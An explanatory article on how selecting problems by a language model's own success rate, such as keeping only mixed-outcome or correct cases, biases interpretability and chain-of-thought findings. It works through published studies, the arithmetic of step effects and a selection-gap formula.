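# How selecting tasks by a model's own success rate biases interpretability conclusions

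## Success rates, interpretability methods and the rules for choosing problems

Interpretability research studies how a neural network, most often a large language model, produces its outputs. Researchers examine the model's internal calculations, or alter the text it writes before answering and observe what changes. These experiments take a lot of resources, so they usually cover few problems, and many researchers choose the problems by how often the model gets them right. This choice can affect the result, because a pattern found on problems the model solves about half the time may be weaker or absent on problems it nearly always solves.

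In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) investigated which sentences in a model's written reasoning influence its final answer. They took 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions, and ran DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a mid-sized open model that writes out its reasoning, ten times on each. They then studied ten problems that the model had solved 25% to 75% of the time, or three to seven times in ten attempts. For each problem, they generated one correct and one incorrect solution, with an average length of about 144 sentences. Their main results are based on these twenty solutions, which cover 1% of the problems they had tried.

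### Why one prompt yields different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, and the software that runs the model uses these to draw one token at random. The temperature T controls how random the draw is by dividing every score, so a token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1. At 0.6, the value Bogdan and colleagues used, the probabilities become roughly 66% and 34%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 100%. Always choosing the most likely token is called greedy decoding.

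In the experiment, the model sampled about 4,200 tokens per solution, and each token affected the ones after it. One early word can lead the model into a wrong approach that the next attempt at the same prompt happens to avoid.

The success rate, p, is the probability that a given model, sampled afresh under fixed settings, answers a given problem correctly. Researchers can't observe p directly, so they estimate it from repeated samples. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) score each response 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if not, then average over K independent samples. They used 50 samples per problem for small models and 5 for a larger model that was more expensive to run. Each sample is a rollout, meaning one completion generated from the prompt or from a partial reasoning trace through to a final answer. The reasoning trace,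 or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that the model writes before that answer. A mixed-outcome problem is one that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so that p lies clearly between 0 and 1.

Success rates need to be measured under fixed settings because combining rollouts from different settings can distort the estimate. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes data in which every set of K rollouts contains one greedy rollout and K − 1 rollouts at temperature 0.7. If K = 8 and a problem has p = 0.5 at temperature 0.7, the set contains 4.5 successes on average when the greedy rollout succeeds and 3.5 when it fails. The apparent success rate is therefore 56% or 44% on average, although the rate at temperature 0.7 is 50% in both cases.

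Difficulty in this literature is therefore relative to one model at one time. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, gets 92% of the items right on a simple sentence-completion task but practically none of the two-digit additions. The far larger Llama-3.1 8B gets 71% of the sentences and 96% of the additions right. Accuracy also depends on a model's settings. Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on mathematics, measured by the majority answer of five, from 86.6% to 92.0% by switching its reasoning effort from low to high. They also found that difficulty scores calibrated on school students predicted this model's failures less well than an estimate read from the model's own internal state.

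A set of problems chosen for one model may not suit another. When Bogdan and colleagues repeated their resampling experiment on a Llama-based model, they reused the ten questions they had picked by the Qwen-based model's success rate. They obtained both correct and incorrect solutions from the second model, but the original filter guaranteed nothing about that model's success rates. Nor would it guarantee anything about an updated version of the first model, which could solve all ten questions every time.

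### Five methods

Resampling from a partial trace means cutting a reasoning trace at some sentence, giving the model everything before the cut, and letting it finish many times. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) describes this as the standard counterfactual tool for interpreting chains of thought. The success rate from that point is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. One of Bogdan and colleagues' problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three bits. The success rate falls over the next few sentences of the trace, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model sets out to convert the number to decimal.

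Resampling also measures a reasoning step's importance, meaning how much including it changes the distribution of final answers. For each sentence, Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 rollouts with it kept and 100 with the trace rewritten from that sentence on. They excluded rewrites whose first sentence meant much the same as the original, then compared the two sets of final answers using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

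Forcing an early answer takes less compute. The experimenter interrupts the trace and appends a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", so that the model must answer immediately. Repeating this after every sentence shows when the answer becomes available. In the base-16 problem, the method does not reveal the importance of sentence 13, because at that point the model has decided to do the conversion but has not yet done it.

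A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. Lugoloobi and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained probes to predict whether it would succeed. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to read the model's final answer partway through the trace, and compared them with forced answers. A probe's success shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

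Ablating a component means removing its contribution and measuring how the model's output changes. The component might be an attention head, which carries information from one position in the text to another. Experimenters set its output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. Bogdan and colleagues ablated up to 512 of their model's 1,920 attention heads while it worked on 32 MATH problems, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from ablating the same number of other heads in the same layers.

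Circuit tracing goes further and tries to identify a circuit, the set of model components that researchers propose as the whole mechanism for a particular behaviour. A much-studied case is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". Researchers run the model on this sentence and replace one component's activation at a time with its activation on a sentence with other names. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" shifts, the component is a candidate for the circuit. As a check, they replace the activations of all components outside the circuit and see whether the model still picks "Mary". Most of this work looks for one circuit per task, though Barez and colleagues also describe newer methods that trace a circuit for a single prompt.

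### Three selection rules

A selection rule is the condition that a problem or answer must meet to enter the analysis. Three are common.

| Selection rule | What researchers keep | What they discard |
|---|---|---|
| Keep mixed-outcome problems | Problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails | Problems that it almost always or almost never solves |
| Keep correct answers | Inputs that the model answers correctly | All of the model's errors |
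| Keep answers that changed under an intervention | Cases in which the answer moved, usually to the option that the intervention favoured | Cases in which the answer stayed put or moved elsewhere |

Researchers choose how wide a range of success rates counts as mixed. Bogdan and colleagues used two ranges in a single paper, 25–75% for resampling and 10–90% for ablations. A similar rule can be applied to tasks without a right answer. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues had the model Qwen3-8B decide 100 times per prompt whether to interview a job applicant, and kept eight prompts on which its verdict varied. On average, the model said "yes" 46% of the time on those prompts. Researchers can also select problems by benchmark. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) takes 30 problems from each of six mathematics sets, which range from school word problems to hard competition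 questions.

Researchers who keep only correct answers generally want to explain how a model performs a task, and they reason that it must first be able to perform it. In the part of their benchmark that looks for specific concepts inside a model, Mueller and colleagues drop every example that the model gets wrong, either in its original form or in any of the altered versions that the experiment uses. Gemma-2 2B, one of their models, answers 65% of the addition problems correctly, so the filter would remove at least a third of them. This rule selects by individual answers, whereas the mixed-outcome rule selects by success rate. If a researcher samples only one answer per problem, a problem with p = 0.6 has a 60% chance of entering the analysis.

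Research on faithfulness, which tests whether a reasoning trace mentions what influenced the answer, typically uses the changed-answer rule. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave twelve models 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of several hints towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched from its unhinted answer to the hinted option, then checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint in those runs only. For the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text, 10,276 of 29,880 hinted runs (34%) met this condition. The faithfulness rate excludes the rest, including runs in which the model had already chosen the hinted option without the hint and runs in which it switched to a third option.

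*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies much the same condition. Macar and colleagues use a version based on rates. They sampled each question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without, and kept 40 problems on which the hint made the hinted answer more frequent by at least ten percentage points.

This rule also selects different cases for different models. Across all hint types, the twelve models Young tested switched to the hinted answer in 20.2% to 44.6% of runs, so comparing their faithfulness rates partly means comparing different sets of questions.

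### True of the selected problems, or of all of them?

More rollouts and better controls help establish whether a finding is true of the problems selected for study. But collecting more data of the same kind won't show whether it is also true of all the problems the conclusion covers, because the selection rule excludes the cases that would decide this.

How much this selection matters depends on how broadly the conclusion is worded. Bogdan and colleagues report that the most influential sentences are typically those that plan or backtrack. If that claim covers only mathematics problems that one model solves between a quarter and three quarters of the time, it needs no evidence from other problems. But the paper's subtitle, "Which LLM Reasoning Steps Matter?", doesn't mention this limit, and a reader could reasonably apply the finding to problems that the model almost always or almost never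 solves.

A circuit that closely matches a model on the prompts the model answers correctly can fail to match it on the prompts it gets wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested four circuits for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, including a hand-built one of 26 attention heads, by replacing all activity outside each circuit with averages. The circuits chose the same name as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answers correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it gets wrong. Errors are rare on this task (225 in one test set of 26,000 prompts), so even an average over all prompts would barely show this failure.

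This result shows that the cases excluded by a correct-answers rule can behave quite differently from the cases included. It does not directly test filtering, because several of the search methods were designed to match the model's output on its errors too and still failed to match most of them.

Whether a finding carries over depends largely on whether the model handles the discarded problems the same way as the ones that were kept. Standard practice tends to assume that it does. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that searching for one circuit per dataset assumes that the model uses the same mechanism on every example, and reports that the usual methods can merge different mechanisms into one circuit when a dataset mixes them. Barez and colleagues complain that published work often relies on carefully selected examples or narrow samples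 and may leave out failures and coverage statistics, which makes it hard to tell how general a result is.

When the finding is an average, the discrepancy is called the selection gap, which is the average among selected cases minus the average among all cases. The share of problems that a rule discards does not determine this gap. If the measured quantity is unrelated to the success rate, dropping 99% of the problems reduces only the precision of the estimate. Dropping 10% may badly distort the average if the quantity has unusual values on those problems.

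## Why researchers study problems that a model solves only some of the time

To find out which sentence in a reasoning trace determined whether the answer was right, a researcher needs a problem that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. If the model gives the same answer on every attempt, nothing it would normally write changes that answer. Problems with mixed outcomes also save computing time and supply both right and wrong solutions to the same question.

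### The Thought Anchors experiments

Bogdan and colleagues express a sentence's importance as a formula. Let S be the sentence and T the one that replaces it in a resampled trace, and let A and A′ stand for the final answers with S kept and with S replaced. Then

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q, it is the sum over all possible answers of P × log(P/Q). Suppose the model is right in 80% of rollouts with the sentence and 40% without it, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. The importance is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38 with natural logarithms. If the model were right 75% of the time without the sentence, the importance would be only about 0.007.

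The semantic filter, T ≉ S, excludes replacements that mean much the same as the original sentence S, since these are little help in finding out what would happen without it. Bogdan and colleagues turned each sentence into a vector with a small embedding model, then compared vectors by cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. They counted T as different from S if the similarity was below 0.8, the median for pairs of original and replacement sentences.

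The filter leaves less data for calculations than for plans, because the model tends to repeat much the same calculation when it resamples one, whereas it often writes a quite different plan. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become noisy when few rewrites (for instance, fewer than ten) differ in meaning, so the scores for calculations are likely to be less certain than those for plans.

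They also left out the later part of many traces. Once the model gave the same answer in more than 98% of resamples, they treated it as converged and analysed no further sentences. This cut-off works much like the 25–75% filter, but within a trace. On a problem that the model solves 99% of the time, it would count as converged from the start, so the trace would contribute no sentences.

OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the sentences by function. Calculations made up 32.7% of them, recalled facts 20.1%, plans 15.5%, and expressions of doubt, including backtracking, 14.0%. Plans and doubts consistently scored higher on importance than calculations and recalled facts. When the model was forced to answer early, calculations changed the answer most instead, because that method misses the effect of a plan until the model has carried it out.

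Plans and doubts again came out ahead on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Bogdan and colleagues conclude that the pattern reflects "fundamental properties of chain-of-thought reasoning". The second experiment supports extending the finding to another model, but offers much less support for extending it to other problems, since it used the same questions.

In an ablation test, Bogdan and colleagues examined whether the model relies on "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few particular earlier sentences, often plans, doubts and self-checks. They ran the model sixteen times on each of the 32 problems in the 10–90% band. The intact model's accuracy was 64.1%. Removing 128 heads made no significant difference, whether or not they were receiver heads. Removing 256 receiver heads lowered accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 52.7% when they removed other heads from the same layers. With 512 heads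 removed, the figures were 27.7% and 37.3%, a statistically significant difference (p-value 0.02). Receiver heads therefore do seem to matter more than others, but the difference was clear only when over a quarter of the model's heads were removed.

### Similar filters elsewhere

The practice is older than *Thought Anchors*. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft trained phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, partly using "pivotal tokens", which are single tokens that sharply raise or lower the chance of a correct answer.

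Abdin and colleagues' main example is a MATH problem that GPT-4o solved 31% of the time. They sampled 529 completions after each token of one solution. At one point GPT-4o wrote "negative", which had a 31% probability, instead of "product", its most likely choice. That turned a probable failure into a likely success. A little later it opened a bracket with "a" where "b" was far more likely, which put success in doubt again. Neither token is necessarily a mistake, as they observe that pivotal tokens are often legitimate choices that lead the model down a path it handles less well.

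Sampling after every token takes a lot of compute, so Abdin and colleagues' search method starts by estimating the chance of success at the beginning and end of a stretch of text. If the two estimates differ by more than a set amount, the method splits the stretch and repeats the process on each part until it reaches single tokens. The researchers applied the search only to questions with a success rate between 0.2 and 0.8. They said this was for sample efficiency, because "pivotal tokens are rare for tasks that are very easy or hard".

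Selecting problems that a model solves only some of the time makes sense for training. Abdin and colleagues wanted pairs of better and worse tokens to train on, so they didn't need to know how common such tokens are across all questions. Interpretability researchers do need to know this if they use the same filter and then describe how the model reasons in general.

Several studies from 2026 use some form of the filter. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) track the probability of success along traces from competition problems. They focus on problems where this probability starts strictly between 0 and 1, because if the model is always correct, "all steps are equally easy to the model". Their summary statistics include only correct traces and exclude problems that the model solves every time.

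*Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) examines what happens when a model extends its reasoning with a transitional word. It samples sixteen traces per question and keeps the questions that produce both right and wrong answers. This filter is much looser than a 25–75% band, because a question the model answers correctly 99% of the time still has about a 15% chance of producing at least one error in sixteen attempts and being included.

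Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build this idea into a training method in *BRIAR*. If the first few attempts at a prompt all succeed or all fail, the method drops the prompt immediately. Otherwise it branches the reasoning at several points, with 85% of the branching at points where the chance of success is between 0.15 and 0.85. The method matched a standard one on a competition benchmark with 2.5 times fewer GPU-hours. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the savings can't be attributed to this success range alone.

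In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 230 problems without filtering by success rate. Some of the problems were chosen at random, and the rest were a complete competition set. They kept one trace per model and problem, whether or not it was correct, for a total of 1,610. Then they ran 64 rollouts at each token and looked for "cliffs", tokens at which the success probability fell by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling noise.

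In wrong traces that contain a cliff, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on school arithmetic 60% of the time when it restarted just before the first cliff token, but only 23% of the time when it restarted just after. Ko and colleagues used fresh rollouts for this comparison, so the gap isn't an artefact of selecting tokens where the first estimates dropped by chance.

Yet the definition of a cliff partly restores the filter. With 64 rollouts, a cliff requires a fall of at least 18 percentage points in success probability, so a trace must first reach 18% to contain one. Of the incorrect traces from Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest model, 52.5% never reached that level. In all thirty of its incorrect traces on AIME 2025, a hard competition set, the success probability stayed below 5%, so none contained a cliff. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers only failures in which the model had a real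 chance of success and lost it. A study's main measure can therefore provide almost no information about hard problems even when the sample includes them.

### Why step effects depend on the success rate

A short derivation shows why pivotal tokens are rare when the success rate is near 0 or 1. Suppose a model writes an n-step trace for a problem with success rate p. Let Vₜ be the probability of success after step t, so V₀ = p. After the last step the answer is known, so Vₙ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The effect of step t is dₜ = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁.

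Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time from some point in the trace. The success rates after each possible next sentence, weighted by the chance that the model writes that sentence, must then average 60%. The next sentence's expected effect on the success rate is therefore always zero, whatever the model has written so far. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

The effects along a trace add up to Vₙ − p. Squaring this sum gives the square of each effect, plus products of pairs of different effects. The products average zero, because the later effect in each pair averages zero whatever the earlier one was. Only the squares remain:

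E[d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²] = E[(Vₙ − p)²] = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Yang and colleagues prove this as a theorem about training. Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, derives the same result from the law of total variance, which here splits the uncertainty about the outcome into one part for each token. In item response theory, p(1 − p) is also the information in a test item under the simplest model.

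The product p(1 − p) is greatest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. At p = 0.95 it is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, less than a fifth as much, and at p = 1 it is zero. Its minimum is 0.1875 within the 25–75% band and 0.09 within the 10–90% band.

| Success rate p | Expected sum of squared effects | Sum of effects, correct trace | Sum of effects, incorrect trace | Upper limit on the average number of steps that move success by 0.2 or more |
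|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | +0.2 | −0.8 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | +0.05 | −0.95 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | (none occur) | 0 |

The last column is relevant to phi-4's filter. A step that moves the success probability by 0.2 or more contributes at least 0.04 to the sum of squares, so traces contain at most p(1 − p)/0.04 such steps on average. This limit is at least four between p = 0.2 and p = 0.8. At p = 0.99 it is about a quarter, so at least three traces in four would have no such step. The real numbers may be far below these limits. Ko and colleagues, who counted only falls, found 709 cliffs in their 1,610 traces.

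Li shows that if the success probability is v, the chance that the next token raises it by c or more is at most the smaller of v/c and (1 − v)/c. For example, if the model has a 2% chance of success, the chance that the next token adds 20 percentage points or more is at most 10%. The same argument limits the chance of a large drop when success is nearly certain.

The same kind of decision can have very different average effects on a model's success rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model starts each problem by choosing between two methods. On the first problem, it picks each method half the time, and the methods succeed 90% and 10% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.5, and the choice raises or lowers it by 0.4 in every trace. On the second problem, 90% of the time the model picks a method that always works, and otherwise it picks one that works half the time. The overall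 success rate is 0.95, and the choice raises it by 0.05 in nine traces out of ten and lowers it by 0.45 in the tenth. The average squared effect of the choice is 0.16 on the first problem and 0.0225 on the second, although the model makes the same kind of decision at the same point in both.

The derivation assumes that the same model writes the trace and the rollouts, under the same settings. It doesn't apply to ablation, which changes the model. A model that solves a problem every time could fail it every time after losing 512 heads. Researchers can leave never-solved problems out of an ablation test because accuracy can't fall below zero, but that reason doesn't apply to easy problems. They might still leave out easy problems because a moderately damaged model may solve them regardless of which set of heads it lost.

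The result also describes the average over traces in the proportions the model produces them. Bogdan and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, which matches the natural mixture when p = 0.5. At p = 0.95, the same sampling would give incorrect traces ten times their natural weight, and in those traces the probability of success has to fall all the way from 0.95 to zero.

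### Small effects on easy problems

On a correct trace, the effects of the steps always add up to 1 − p, because the probability of success starts at p and ends at 1. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, all the steps of a correct solution together add five percentage points. Within a single trace, rises and falls may partly cancel. But Bachmann and colleagues prove that, averaged over correct traces, the success probability never falls from one token to the next, so the average contributions are all zero or positive and add up to those five points.

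Bachmann and colleagues' proof is about the average, so individual correct traces can rise and fall erratically without really contradicting it. They were surprised by how erratic these traces were, and write that this goes against their proof.

They measured how often correct traces contain an "insight", a sharp rise in success over a short stretch of text, and the results are consistent with this arithmetic. For Qwen2.5-7B, 62% of correct traces had an insight on AIME 2024, compared with 24% on MATH-500, which is generally easier. All six models they tested on both sets had fewer insights on MATH-500, though for Qwen3-32B the drop was only from 36% to 28%. On an easier problem, the success rate starts higher and has less room to rise, so sharp rises should be less common even if the model reasons in exactly the same way. The two sets also differ in ways other than difficulty, so the arithmetic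 may not explain the whole drop.

Reasoning steps can have small effects whether or not the model needs them. If a model knows the answer before it starts writing, or if it needs every line of its calculation but never gets one wrong, its success probability is close to 1 from start to finish, and no step changes it much. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* predicts smaller step effects on easier datasets "because reasoning is largely superfluous". That may be true of some problems, but small effects are not evidence for it.

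Bachmann and colleagues illustrate this with long multiplication, which a model may do reliably and still be unable to skip. To find out whether the model needs the calculation, an experimenter has to make a change the model wouldn't make by itself, such as deleting the calculation or putting an error into it.

The arithmetic also doesn't determine which steps have the largest effects, because it fixes only the expected sum of the squared effects, not how much plans, doubts and calculations each contribute. On problems that the model solves 95% of the time, planning sentences could still have the largest effects, with all the effects smaller, or another kind of sentence could.

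### How far this applies to the Thought Anchors measure

Bogdan and colleagues measured importance by a KL divergence between distributions of answers, so the p(1 − p) result applies to their scores only by analogy. Unlike a change in success probability, their measure counts a shift from one wrong answer to another. It also compares a sentence only with replacements that differ in meaning, however rarely the model would write them. On an easy problem, a sentence that the model writes 97 times in 100 could get a high score because the other three attempts led to wrong answers, and the estimate would be noisiest in such cases.

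A related measure is the KL divergence of the answer distribution after each step from the distribution before it. Its expected sum along the trace equals the entropy of the final answer, a standard measure of how unpredictable that answer is. In natural units, the entropy is 0.69 for two equally likely answers, 0.20 for a 95–5 split, and zero for one certain answer. This is the closest parallel to Bogdan and colleagues' scores, but the total doesn't constrain them because their formula puts the two distributions in the opposite order and applies the semantic filter.

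The parallel suggests that this kind of measure behaves differently on easy and hard problems. If a model nearly always answers correctly, its answers hardly vary, and there is little for any sentence to change. A model that never answers correctly may still give a dozen different wrong answers, and a sentence could have a large effect on which one it gives. The arithmetic reason for discarding never-solved problems therefore holds for measures based on correctness but is much weaker for this one.

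A low score can also have a cause unrelated to difficulty. Macar and colleagues, who use the same formula as a baseline, point out that reasoning models often restate a deleted idea a few sentences later, which leaves the final answer unchanged even if the idea was essential. Their stricter measure counts only rollouts in which the idea never returns.

### Cost, statistical power and the need for both outcomes

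One practical reason to choose mixed-outcome problems is to save compute. Bogdan and colleagues needed only one set of 100 rollouts for each sentence position, because the rollouts that keep one sentence also serve as those that replace the next. If they resampled at every position, twenty traces of about 144 sentences required roughly 288,000 rollouts. Treating all 1,000 screened problems the same way would have required nearly 29 million. Screening took only 10,000 attempts, although ten attempts per problem give a rough estimate of p.

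Finer resolution takes even more compute. Ko and colleagues estimate that the number of tokens they must generate grows with the square of a trace's length, since a longer trace has more positions to test and more text to complete from each. Their whole experiment took 4,047 hours on A100 GPUs, with an average of about half an hour for a school arithmetic trace and about seven and a half hours for an AIME trace. That is a lot of GPU time to use on a trace in which nothing can change.

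Studying problems with a success rate near 50% does increase statistical power, but effect sizes alone overstate the gain because sampling noise is also larger there. Spread over 144 sentences, a sum of squares of 0.25 (p = 0.5) gives a typical effect of about 4.2 percentage points per sentence, and a sum of 0.0475 (p = 0.95) gives about 1.8. With 100 rollouts, the standard error of an estimated success rate is 5 points at 50% and 2.2 points at 95%, so the ratio of effect to noise is about the same in both cases.

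The problems differ in how their effects are spread across traces. In the invented example with two methods, every trace for the first problem contains a large effect at the point where the model chooses. For the second problem, only one trace in ten does, so a researcher who sampled ten traces would have a 35% chance of seeing none. Studies that count only steps with effects above a fixed size, such as 0.2, miss even more, because they exclude the smaller effects on easy problems however precisely the researcher measures them.

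Hard problems also make it difficult to measure the effect of a single step. Li analyses a chain of decisions that must all go right, and shows that the number of rollouts needed to measure the value of one correct decision grows in proportion to 1/P, where P is the chance of success after that decision. If P is 1%, 100 rollouts contain one success on average, so a researcher can hardly tell a step that doubled the chance of success from one that did nothing.

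Many questions about reasoning call for both right and wrong solutions. Comparing solutions to the same problem keeps the topic, wording and difficulty the same, although the comparison can still mislead if the researcher doesn't allow for how rare one of the outcomes is. The comparison is impossible on a problem that the model always solves, and it takes many samples on one that the model nearly always solves. When the model's success rate p is 0.5, a researcher has to sample two solutions on average to get a wrong one. At p = 0.95 the average is twenty, and at p = 0.99 it is a hundred. If a measured quantity varies equally among right and wrong solutions, estimating the difference between their averages with the same precision takes about 5.3 times as many samples at p = 0.95 as at p = 0.5.

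## How filtering by success changes a measured average

Reasoning steps have more room to affect the outcome on problems that a model solves about half the time, so their average effect is likely to be larger on those problems than on a whole benchmark. The size of the difference depends on the share of problems filtered out and on how much the average effect differs between those problems and the ones kept.

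### A formula for the selection gap

Let A be whatever a researcher measures on each case, such as an importance score, or a value that is 1 if a trace contains an influential step and 0 if it doesn't. Let S be 1 if the researcher keeps a case and 0 otherwise, and let E be the average over all cases, kept or not.

The average of S is the share of cases kept, P(S = 1). The product AS equals A for a kept case and zero for a discarded one, so E[AS] is the total of A among the kept cases, divided by the number of all cases. Dividing again by the share kept gives the average among the kept cases alone:

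E[A | S = 1] = E[AS] / P(S = 1)

The selection gap is this average minus E[A]. Over a common denominator, it becomes

gap = (E[AS] − E[A] × P(S = 1)) / P(S = 1) = Cov(A, S) / P(S = 1)

because the expression in brackets is the covariance of A and S. It is positive if the kept cases have higher values of A than the rest, negative if they have lower values, and zero if the two groups have the same average.

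*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) derives this formula for studies that keep only correct answers. The derivation does not depend on why a case was kept, so the formula also applies when cases are selected by a band of success rates, by whether the answer changed, or by a researcher's personal choice. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) uses the same formula for surveys, where S records whether a person responded, and traces it to work by Hartley and Ross in 1954. The formula is exact and needs no assumptions about probability, provided that the recorded values of A are right.

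There is an equivalent form that is easier to read. The overall average is a weighted average of the kept and discarded groups, so

gap = (share discarded) × (average among kept − average among discarded)

### An invented example

Suppose a benchmark has three kinds of problem, and a researcher wants to know what share of reasoning traces contain an influential step. The numbers in this example are invented.

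| Kind of problem | Share of benchmark | Traces with an influential step | Contribution to the full average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 20% | 12 points |
| Mixed-outcome | 25% | 90% | 22.5 points |
| Never solved | 15% | 40% | 6 points |
| All | 100% | 40.5% | 40.5 points |

A researcher who keeps only the mixed-outcome problems finds an influential step in 90% of traces, 49.5 percentage points above the true average of 40.5%. In the formula, E[AS] is 0.225 and E[A] × P(S = 1) is 0.405 × 0.25, or 0.10125. The covariance is therefore 0.12375, and dividing it by 0.25 gives 0.495. The second form gives the same result, since 24% of the discarded traces have an influential step and 0.75 × (90 − 24) is 49.5.

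Another selection rule can produce a gap in the opposite direction on the same benchmark. Suppose the model always solves the easy problems and solves the mixed-outcome ones half the time. The researcher samples one answer per problem and keeps the correct ones, so easy problems make up 83% of the kept cases. If right and wrong traces on the mixed-outcome problems are equally likely to contain an influential step, the measured share is 32.1%, which is 8.4 points too low. Readers therefore can't tell whether a study's average is too high or too low just from knowing that it filtered by success.

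A larger sample doesn't correct this error. With unlimited traces from the mixed-outcome problems, the estimate would settle at 90% and still be 49.5 points off. Guessing 100% or 0% based on a single trace drawn at random from the whole benchmark would be slightly more accurate, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 49.1 points.

Even very weak selection can cancel out most of the benefit of a large sample. Meng used a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting a preference. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters (about 2.3 million people) would be no more accurate than answers from a random sample of about 400.

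Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, show the same problem with ratings of chatbot responses. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, and analysed these as if they were random samples. The error in average satisfaction persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

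### A measured gap on arithmetic tasks

Measuring a selection gap requires results for the cases that a filter would discard. Pan and Pan obtained them by using arithmetic tasks whose answers a program can compute. Each task is a set of whole-number calculations in which later steps use earlier results. They changed one intermediate value, for instance by replacing a step with "S3 = 12 (given)", and had the program compute the new answer. A model "complied" if it gave that new answer, so they could measure compliance whether or not the model had solved the original task.

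The four tested models, from ZhipuAI and DeepSeek, each solved some but not all of the original tasks. Each model gave one answer per task with greedy decoding.

| Model | Tasks | Originals solved | Compliance, all tasks | Compliance, solved tasks | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | +7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | +6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
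| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | +2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | +1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

GLM-5.3 complied on 299 of the 515 tasks it had solved (58.1%) and on 208 of the 485 it had not (42.9%). The filter discards the unsolved 48.5% of tasks, which raises the model's average compliance by 48.5% of that 15.2-point difference, or 7.4 points. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered averages is smaller for GLM-5.2 because its compliance differed by only about 7.5 points between solved and unsolved tasks, and because it solved more tasks, so the filter discards only 21% of them. Two other models solved every task, so the filter removed nothing and the gap was zero.

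The intervals for DeepSeek-v4-pro and GLM-5.2 include zero, so the evidence for a gap in either model alone is weak. In Pan and Pan's main test, which pools all four models, the odds of compliance were 1.70 times as high on solved tasks as on unsolved ones (p < 0.000001). Without GLM-5.3, which supplied most of the data, the association was weaker but still statistically significant (p = 0.025). Pan and Pan counted missing or unreadable answers as non-compliant, which slightly increased all four gaps. When they excluded those answers, GLM-5.3's gap was 7.1 points.

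Pan and Pan treat compliance as a measure of faithfulness, meaning whether the model's answer depends on its reasoning steps. But the models saw each altered task as a fresh prompt, not as an edit to their own reasoning, so complying is much like solving a second, closely related problem. A model that can solve one is more likely to solve the other, so one would expect a positive gap. The experiment shows that a correct-answers filter can shift an average by several points. It gives less evidence about how far the filter would shift a measure based on editing a model's own trace, and it doesn't test a 25–75% band.

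### Difficulty as a common cause

The gap can arise even if compliance and correctness don't affect each other. If a model is more likely to fail both the original and the altered version of a hard task, then keeping only the tasks whose originals it solved leaves a sample of easier tasks, on which compliance is also higher.

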